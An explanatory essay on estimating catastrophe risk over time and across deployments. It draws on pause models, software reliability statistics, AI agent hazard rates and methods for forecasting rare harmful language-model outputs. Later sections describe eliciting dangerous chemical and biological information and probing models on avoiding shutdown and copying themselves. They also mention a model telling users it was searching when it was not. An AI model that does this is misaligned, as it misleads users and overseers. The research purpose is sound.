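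An agreement between countries to pause AI development can lower the hazard from AI, but the agreement may become more likely to collapse the longer it lasts. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that is six months behind would at first need twelve months to catch up with a paused leader. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it could secretly catch up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to discover the effort and respond. In this example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for about nineteen months, or for more than twenty-five if both also carry out safety research that the other can verify. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

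### Faster progress and a lower eventual probability

Economists have used the same kind of calculation to argue for faster technological growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the point that halting that growth isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. It finds that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero "and may easily be high".

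The argument uses a change of variables, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

This is the state hazard formula with all of technology in place of AI capability. Faster progress means less time at each level. If the total hazard is finite, a general acceleration lowers it and raises the chance of surviving forever. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration might make an infinite total finite.

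Near-term risk can rise at the same time. Suppose that humanity will spend fifty years at a technology level with a hazard of 0.1% a year, then fifty years at a level with 1% a year, and will be safe after that. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time at each level:

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe within 50 years | 4.9% | 24.0% |
| Eventual probability of catastrophe | 42.3% | 24.0% |

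The acceleration makes catastrophe within fifty years about five times as likely, because it brings the dangerous years forward. But it also reduces the number of dangerous years, which cuts the chance of catastrophe ever happening by more than two fifths.

Stopping at the first level, by contrast, would keep the fifty-year probability at 4.9% but make catastrophe eventually certain, because the 0.1% annual risk would continue forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world that keeps returning to the technology of 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century repeatedly.

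All this assumes that the future will be safer, but the change of variables gives no reason to expect that. The 2024 version therefore adds a model of government policy. In this model, x is the fraction of the available technology's benefits that people consume, with the rest given up for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and x stays the same. If people also halve x, they consume as much as before and the hazard falls to half its original level. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government chooses more safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, the cumulative hazard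 is finite.

Real governments and companies may not behave like this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough. A race in which each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for others may be such a failure.

Step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, weakens the case for speed. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing all of them sooner leaves the eventual probability of catastrophe unchanged, and never doing the most advanced ones lowers it. Doing many experiments at once may also be more dangerous than doing them one after another. Suppose technology advances v levels per decade, with a state hazard of 0.04 per decade and a step hazard of 0.01 × v² per decade. One level takes 1/v decades, so the hazard for each level is 0.04/v + 0.01 × v. This is 0.05 at a speed of one, 0.04 at two and 0.05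 again at four, so the safest speed is two. A lower state hazard would reduce the safest speed, but only a state hazard of zero would reduce it to zero. In a passage from the new version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that the safest growth rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

This conclusion is about permanent growth rates, so it doesn't rule out a temporary pause. It is also about technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

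They also give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose that the world becomes more dangerous as technology advances, while safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard rate is A × x, where A = (1+t)^k is the level of technology and x = 1/(1+t)² falls as safety measures improve, so the hazard rate equals (1+t)^(k−2). If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the world has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster, with k at 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

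The counterexample shows why delay can be better in Gan's model while speed is better in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model. In Gan's main scenario, researchers learn the same amount from a month of safety research at a given share of compute however advanced the AI is, so extra months bring extra safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, safety depends only on the level of technology, so waiting at a given level adds no safety. Gan gets a similar result when safety research is useless and the lab only moves more slowly.

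Whether to slow AI development therefore depends partly on what safety researchers need. If they mainly need time to think and run experiments, delay is valuable. If they need stronger models to study, or to do the research for them, they will learn less during a pause. Gan cites an argument by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. That suggests safety depends on both time and technology, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

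### Does the danger end?

Gan's 75% covers only the takeoff. The model assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top human experts, for example because an AI still under control can help make its successors safe. Under this assumption, 75% is also the eventual probability.

The assumption greatly affects the result. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month. If it continued from there, with safety research still reducing it by 8.3% a month, the later hazard would add up to about 0.6/0.086, or 7, which is five times the hazard of the takeoff itself. The eventual probability of catastrophe would then be above 99.9%.

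Gan tests a version with this continuing danger, but scales down all the hazards to keep the eventual probability of catastrophe at 75%. Only about a sixth of the cumulative hazard then falls within the eighteen-month takeoff, so the probability of catastrophe in that period is about 21%. Two people who agree that the eventual risk is 75% could therefore still disagree by a factor of more than three about the risk during the takeoff.

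The disagreement also affects which policies seem worthwhile. One proposal would make labs use older models for their AI research, which slows development most near the end of the takeoff. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.8 percentage points. If the danger continues after the takeoff, the reduction is 29.8 points, because the additional safety knowledge keeps protecting people.

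The hope that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger is called the "time of perils" hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace its best-known statement to the astronomer Carl Sagan. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defense.

EA Forum's *time of perils* lists several reasons to believe the time of perils hypothesis, drawn from a comment by Carl Shulman. Space settlements would protect humanity from a disaster in one place. AI that shares human goals could block threats from AI that doesn't. Advanced technology could also make policies extremely stable, so that the same AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

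These reasons are stronger against some dangers than others. Settlements on other planets would help against a pandemic or a nuclear war, but a hostile AI could follow people there. The protective AI and the AI police would help only if people had already learned to make them reliable. Stability could also preserve a terrible outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship. Still, the reasons only have to show that the hazard will fall fast enough, even if it never reaches zero.

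People also mean different things by the end of the dangerous period. It might end when AI first matches human abilities, when researchers learn how to keep much more capable systems safe, or when the world also has institutions that can govern those systems. Choosing a later event makes it more plausible that little danger remains afterward, but lengthens the dangerous period and raises the probability of catastrophe within it. If someone defines the end as the point at which humanity is secure, the claim that the danger ends there is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

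Even a successful transition to advanced AI might not be final. A later war or pandemic could destroy the technology without killing everyone, and the survivors' descendants would have to develop AI again. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of permanent catastrophe, and each success has a 10% chance of a later collapse that forces humanity to start again. The eventual probability of permanent catastrophe, q, then satisfies q = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × q, so it is about 22%. If the chance of a later collapse is 50%, the eventual probability is 33%, and if every success eventually ends in collapse, it is 100%. A forecast that covers only the first attempt would be 20% in every case. Later attempts could be safer if the survivors kept what the first civilization had learned, or more dangerous if they had lost it.

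## What a record without catastrophe can show

A forecast needs an estimate of the hazard rate. If a catastrophe has never happened, the only direct evidence about its rate is how long the world has gone without it. Engineers have the same problem with software that must almost never fail. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a common requirement that critical systems in passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They ask how anyone could know that a computer system meets this requirement when the best possible test result is a long run without failure.

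### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Suppose a system has a constant but unknown hazard rate λ and has run for t hours without failing. The chance of such a run is e^(−λt), which is high if λ is low. Littlewood and Strigini start from a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of λ after the test is then proportional to e^(−λt). To make the total probability one, multiply by t. For any given λ, the chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs), and averaging over all values of λ gives

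P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure and an engineer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will last another 1,000 is one half. The engineer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of lasting another billion. The engineer can be 95% confident of no failure for only one nineteenth of the time the system has already run, and 99% confident for only one ninety-ninth.

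The same density gives an upper limit on the hazard rate. The probability that λ is above some value x is e^(−xt), which equals 5% when xt is ln 20, or about 3. So there is a 95% chance that the rate is below about 3/t. The limit can also be justified without a prior, because a system with a rate of 3/t would have had a 95% chance of failing by time t. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the limit is 0.003 an hour, three million times the aircraft requirement.

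The calculation is harder to apply to nuclear war, because the hazard rate has varied so much, but it still gives a rough limit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so by 2026 rival nuclear powers had existed for 77 years without a nuclear war. The upper limit is 3.9% a year, well above Hellman's estimate of 1%. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without a war is 46%, and at 0.1% it is 93%. The record therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of only two. Someone who began by thinking 1% four times as likely as 0.1% should still think it twice as likely. The evidence may be weaker still for extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it.

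Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a system was built. But strong confidence after a short test has to come mostly from confidence before it. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. The engineer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raise it by only 4.2 percentage points.

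### Where the eventual probability comes from

With a flat prior, t/(t + s) goes to zero as s increases, so the system is certain to fail eventually, however long it has run safely. This certainty comes from the prior, which spreads belief over a continuous range of rates and so gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. Any constant rate above zero eventually leads to failure.

Suppose instead that an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, the engineer doesn't know its hazard rate but assigns it an exponential distribution with a mean of one failure per 1,000 hours. A faulty system then has a 50% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure, while a fault-free system is certain to do so. After such a run, the chance that the system is fault-free rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

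The table compares this engineer with two others after the same 1,000 clean hours. One was sure from the start that the system was faulty. The other agrees that the system had a 50% chance of being very good, but thinks even a very good system fails once in a billion hours.

| Future operation | Probability of failure, if surely faulty | If 50% likely to be perfect | If 50% likely to fail once in a billion hours |
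|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.50% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 hours | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 100,000 hours | 98.0% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| No end date | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |

The last two columns agree for more than a decade of continuous running, yet the eventual probabilities are 33% and 100%. They differ only because of whether the best possible rate is zero or one in a billion, which no test of practical length could determine.

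With enough testing, all three engineers agree that the near-term risk is low. After 100,000 hours without a failure, each puts the risk over the next ten hours at or below 0.01%. The engineer who allowed for perfection now puts the probability of eventual failure at only 1%, but the other two still put it at 100%, as they would after any amount of testing.

No run of tests can show that a rate is exactly zero, so belief in a zero rate has to rest on something else. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good practice in avoiding, removing and ruling out bugs is evidence for a "probability of perfection", not for any particular failure rate above zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) takes the most pessimistic prior that fits an assessor's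 stated beliefs. It finds that the chance of surviving a very long future shrinks to the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the software has no faults.

It is reasonable to hope that a nuclear reactor's shutdown system is perfect, since it may need only a few lines of code, but perfection is hard to imagine in a large AI model that millions of people use in ways its developer did not plan. The closest equivalent for AI would be a future in which the cumulative hazard levels off because safety keeps improving or the exposure ends. No finite record can establish that this will happen, so the case for it has to rest on arguments about policy and technology.

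The possibility that a system is perfect also matters when the tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that an assessor's most pessimistic confidence in a system can rise at first, peak and then fall toward zero, even though every test succeeds. This happens because a good system with a small failure rate should eventually fail an independent test, while a bad system could pass forever if the tests keep repeating the same easy case. The longer the run of successes, the better the second explanation fits. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the problem disappears if the system may be perfect, because a perfect system also passes every test.

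### How many years of data a forecast needs

Ecologists have more evidence than the absence of an extinction, because yearly counts show how close a population has come to the threshold. Even so, they have argued for decades about how far ahead they can forecast. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) traces the dispute to Ludwig, who warned in 1999 that short series of counts give very wide confidence intervals. Fieberg and Ellner concluded in 2000 that reliable forecasts typically extend only 10% to 20% of the length of the monitoring period. If so, the Red List's hundred-year criterion would require 500 to 1,000 years of monitoring.

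The difficulty is that nobody knows the population's true average growth rate. If yearly growth varies with standard deviation σ, the estimated average from n yearly changes has a standard error of σ/√n. Over a forecast of T years this error grows to σT/√n, while the population's random variation grows only to σ√T. The ratio of the two is √(T/n), so uncertainty about the average matters more as the forecast gets longer relative to the data. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give the resulting 95% confidence interval as

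Φ(z − 1.96√(T/n)) to Φ(z + 1.96√(T/n)),

where Φ is the bell-curve function in the first-passage formula and Φ(z) is the estimated probability of falling to the threshold. This is a best case, which assumes perfect counts, a known σ and a distant threshold.

| Length of forecast | Interval if the estimate is 50% | Interval if the estimate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the record | 27% to 73% | 0.2% to 4% |
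| One fifth of the record | 19% to 81% | 0.07% to 7% |
| As long as the record | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0% to 36% |
| Five times the record | 0% to 100% | 0% to 98% |

Some researchers disputed that long forecasts were hopeless. Hakoyama describes a test on 21 long-monitored populations in which the models' projections closely matched what happened later. Critics replied that the forecasts were right on average, but the interval for any single species was too wide to be much use. Then Holmes and colleagues applied their method to more than a hundred 20-year series of vertebrate counts, and many of their intervals for the next 20 to 50 years covered only a fraction of the range from 0 to 1.

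Ellner and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides, wrote a joint reply. They found that the criticism still holds for any estimate between about 25% and 75%, but that many vertebrate populations change so little at random from year to year that few estimates fall in that range. The median σ in the vertebrate data was 0.08, whereas studies that found extreme uncertainty typically used 0.3 to 0.7.

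One of their cases is a population with 25 yearly counts, an average decline of about 10% a year and a σ of 0.08. By their formula, the chance that it falls to a tenth of its present size within ten years is below 0.01%, even at the top of the confidence interval. Within fifty years the chance is above 97%, even at the bottom. At 23 years, the interval runs from about 3% to 98%. The ecologist can be confident that the population won't fall that far within ten years and that it will within fifty, but can't say much about when in between it will happen.

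Hakoyama's more exact intervals support the view that a limited record can be enough if the risk is very low or very high. Three 64-year series of catches put the Japanese eel's extinction risk well below the levels that criterion E sets for Endangered and Critically Endangered species. The eel is officially listed as Endangered under a different criterion, based on its decline in numbers. Short records may also be better for comparing risks than for estimating absolute risk. *Reliability of absolute and relative predictions of population persistence* found that reliable forecasts need several decades of data, but that ten years are sometimes enough to rank populations by risk. Under some conditions, though, the rankings consistently came out backward.

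These successes depend on a strong trend and on dynamics that stay the same. Ellner and Holmes warn that forecasts based only on yearly variation leave out new predators, habitat loss and rare disasters, and that 100-year forecasts clearly do not cover every risk. Most of the concern about AI is about a new threat that, like a new predator, would be missing from past data.

### Why survivors look safer

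The hazard rate of a group can fall even if none of its members becomes safer. Strigini (2025) illustrates the starting point with newly certified airliner models. Suppose 90% of them have a one in ten million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a one in a hundred chance. A passenger on the first flight of a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is among the riskier 10%.

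After an airliner model has made 500 flights without an accident, the risk on its next flight is about one in 135,000. After 1,000 accident-free flights, it is about one in seven million. The risk falls even though no airliner has improved, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident by then, so a model with a clean record is very probably a good one.

If a decade passes without an AI catastrophe, a person who was unsure of the hazard rate should lower their estimate, even if developers learned nothing in that decade and the true rate never changed. Taking the lower estimate as a sign that the hazard had fallen would be like concluding from the accident rate alone that the airliners were getting safer with use. Safety research might reduce the hazard itself, but a belief that the rate was low all along gives no reason to expect further improvement.

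### The half-life of an AI agent

Researchers have run into this problem with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps without supervision. The agents' failures here are ordinary, such as a program that doesn't work, and none of the numbers below is the probability of a catastrophe.

METR, a research organization that tests AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR calls this the agent's time horizon, but it measures ability and is unrelated to the time horizon of a risk estimate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. METR's time horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance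 of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies that it should succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. For a 99% success rate, the tasks would have to be 51 seconds long. Ord suggested that long tasks have many steps, that a mistake in any of them can ruin the result, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

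Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Ord puts the constant-hazard prediction for twelve hours at 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4%. The gap is therefore larger than Ord supposed.

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. New fits to METR's data used the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to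 fail as it gets further into a task.

The change matters most far from the 50% length. With a half-life of an hour, a constant hazard gives a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-hour task, while a k of 0.6 gives about 6%. But a k of 0.6 also reduces the length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, from 52 seconds to about three. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length twenty times as long as the Weibull's, so Ord calls these high-reliability figures "deeply uncertain".

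But a falling curve may be the airliner effect again. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents tend to fail even short tasks if they are hard, and the long tasks they complete are mostly easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates alone can't rule it out. Any Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose true k is 0.6 or any higher value, if difficulty varies in the right way. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and got a fitted k of 0.53.

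Zhao's solution is to run the same agent on the same task twice. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, both runs succeed as often as a single run does. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the chance that both runs succeed is the square of the chance that a single run does. Real agents fall between these two cases, and k can be calculated from where they fall.

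Running a task twice exposes the agent to twice the cumulative hazard of running it once. If the hazard is constant, a single task twice as long has the same effect. If the hazard rises during the task, a single task less than twice as long is enough, because its later minutes are more dangerous. If cumulative hazard is proportional to task length raised to the power k, the single task must be 2^(1/k) times as long. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it also succeeds twice in a row on half of all 30-minute tasks, the lengths differ by a factor of two and k is 1. If it instead does this on 42-minute tasks, the factor is about 1.4 and k is 2, which means the hazard rises. If it does this on 15-minute tasks, the factor is four and k is 0.5, which means the hazard falls.

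Zhao applied this to METR's two public data releases, one with 41,629 runs of 170 tasks and the other with 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. Runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty server, which would make the hazard seem to rise, so Zhao also compared runs from batches started at least an hour apart. In the main analyses, no model's 95% confidence interval showed a falling hazard. The comparison across batches showed a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models in the earlier release, and for three of the five that had enough data in the later one.

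The result is fragile, however. When Zhao used only tasks in the later release whose human times were measured, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise in hazard. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time, the hazard will appear to rise even if it doesn't. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

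Researchers had tens of thousands of agent runs, many failures and the freedom to repeat any task, and they still disagree about whether an agent's hazard rises or falls. Estimates of catastrophe lack most of this evidence, because nobody can repeat the years since 1945 to see how often they end in nuclear war.

### When the system changes

All these methods assume that the system in the forecast is the same as the one in the record. Even a bug fix can break this assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair may add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the program could become. Operation can give confidence in the repair only after the program has run for a long time again. If an AI company replaced its model every six months and nothing carried over from the old one, a flat prior would never support a 95% forecast of no catastrophe for more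 than about ten days ahead.

A safe record in one set of conditions is usually some evidence of safety in another, and engineers have tried to work out how much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. Dangerous conditions make up 9% of summer driving scenarios, compared with 14% in winter. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one scenario in a thousand. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that minimum to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would.

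So the old record loses nearly nine tenths of its value as evidence, even though the car is the same and the new conditions are probably easier. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor still isn't sure that summer is as safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car's software for future work.

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by expanding slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose using each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. Each forecast covers only a limited future period, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls a "confidence horizon". This approach suits a car that stays the same while the fleet grows, but it helps less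 if each expansion also brings a more capable AI model.

An assessor could instead look at the record of the developer's methods across products. If n products in a row have met their safety requirement, a flat prior on the methods' success rate gives the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting its own, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. After ten safe AI models, the chance that the eleventh is also safe would be 11/12, leaving a risk of about 8%. Even this figure assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Consecutive AI models can differ sharply, as they did on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test.

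## From the risk of one use to the risk of a whole deployment

Since one AI model can behave very differently from the next, a useful risk estimate usually covers a single system, used in a stated way for a limited time. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls that time the deployment window. A safety case is a developer's argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where it will operate. The developer might argue, for example, that the probability of catastrophe over the deployment window is below 0.1%. The system includes the models, the ordinary software around them and the humans involved, so a company that halves its monitoring staff has changed the system even if the models stay the same.

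Tests show what a model does with one query or one task. To estimate this probability, the assessor has to work out what those results imply for the millions or billions of uses in the window.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

To do this, an assessor picks a unit of exposure, estimates the risk per unit and counts the units in the window. If each of n units has a small probability p of causing the catastrophe, and the units are independent, the probability for the whole window is

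1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The product np is the cumulative hazard, counted in uses instead of years. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day (n), each with a one in a million chance of a harmful output (p). The model produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The footnote gives that chance as 100%, which is the sum of the individual risks.

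Risk per query is a natural measure when a single answer can do harm, such as by giving instructions for making a weapon. For an AI agent, risk per task is often better, because a harmful plan may take hundreds of steps that each look innocent. Risk per month suits dangers that exist whether or not anyone is using the model, such as the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The number of copies running at once also matters if they can act together.

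An estimate of risk per month goes out of date quickly when use is growing. If a harm has a one in a billion chance per query, the risk is 3% in a month with 30 million queries and 26% in a month with ten times as many. The estimate per query stays accurate as use grows, but not if people start to send different kinds of queries.

Keeping the risk of a failure below 0.1% over a billion queries requires a failure rate below one in a trillion per query. If a test of t queries produces no failures, it supports an upper limit of about 3/t on that rate, so the developer would need to run three trillion queries without a failure, three thousand times as many as in the deployment. Any practical method therefore has to use more information from each test query than whether it passed or failed.

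### Forecasting the worst query

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behavior. If that probability is one in a thousand, the model will almost certainly pass a test that tries the query once, but the probability shows how close the model came to failing.

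Jones and colleagues measure how fast the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect that at high scores the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line:

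ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one at which S = 1/n, so

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(Their printed version has the wrong sign in front of b.) They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a standard distribution for extreme values.

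The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, one query in ten thousand will have an elicitation probability above 0.2%, one in a hundred thousand above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. The highest elicitation probability in the test was about one in ten thousand, but a deployment of a million queries should include some with probabilities hundreds of times as high.

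Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about nineteen dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each topic, so they could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against the rest. The main tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, the behavior was producing one particular sentence containing dangerous information, because they could calculate its probability without generating thousands of answers.

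They forecast three quantities. One was the elicitation probability of the worst query, and another was the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability. The most relevant to a deployment window is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior if every query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which an estimate was typically off.

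| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a set level | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, up to 500,000 queries | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The bell curve does so badly because it mostly describes average queries, while the danger comes from a few extreme ones. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Larger tests helped. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten.

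An error factor of 19 is still large for a decision about a threshold. If the forecast aggregate risk is 0.1%, the true risk could easily be 0.005% or 1.9%.

The method also worked for behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it has the chance to act.

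These deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line could be extended to billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation", but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also propose applying the method to live traffic, where the rise of the highest scores could indicate how much longer a deployment can safely continue, and the developer could shorten the deployment window accordingly.

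### Queries missing from the test

The forecast assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail on real user prompts even when this assumption holds. They used prompts marked as toxic in the public dataset WildChat, and measured the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, which they picked to show a large error, it was about sixty times too low.

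The forecast is too low if the curve of scores bends upward beyond the test. It can also miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. All the highest scores in the test then come from ordinary prompts, and if these carry little information about the rare kind, fitting the line differently won't correct the forecast.

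Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Their main method lets each prompt's score influence training only in the direction that lowers that prompt's risk, since a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the developer needs examples of the rare prompts to train on, so the method doesn't protect against kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

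Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to stand for all harmful answers. They alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the altered version gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed ten to twenty times fewer samples.

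Angell and colleagues show that a single trial can miss much of the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording mattered even more. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when another model rephrased the request without attempting any trickery. Angell and colleagues could forecast the worst case for unseen wordings, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set and contained rephrasings of the same requests, so this was easier than forecasting a real deployment.

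Companies can test a new model in conditions closer to real use by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Across 20 kinds of bad behavior and several releases, the rates forecast this way were typically off by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. That forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while telling the user it was searching. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the old model's rates would continue, though it usually did better when a rate changed by half or more.

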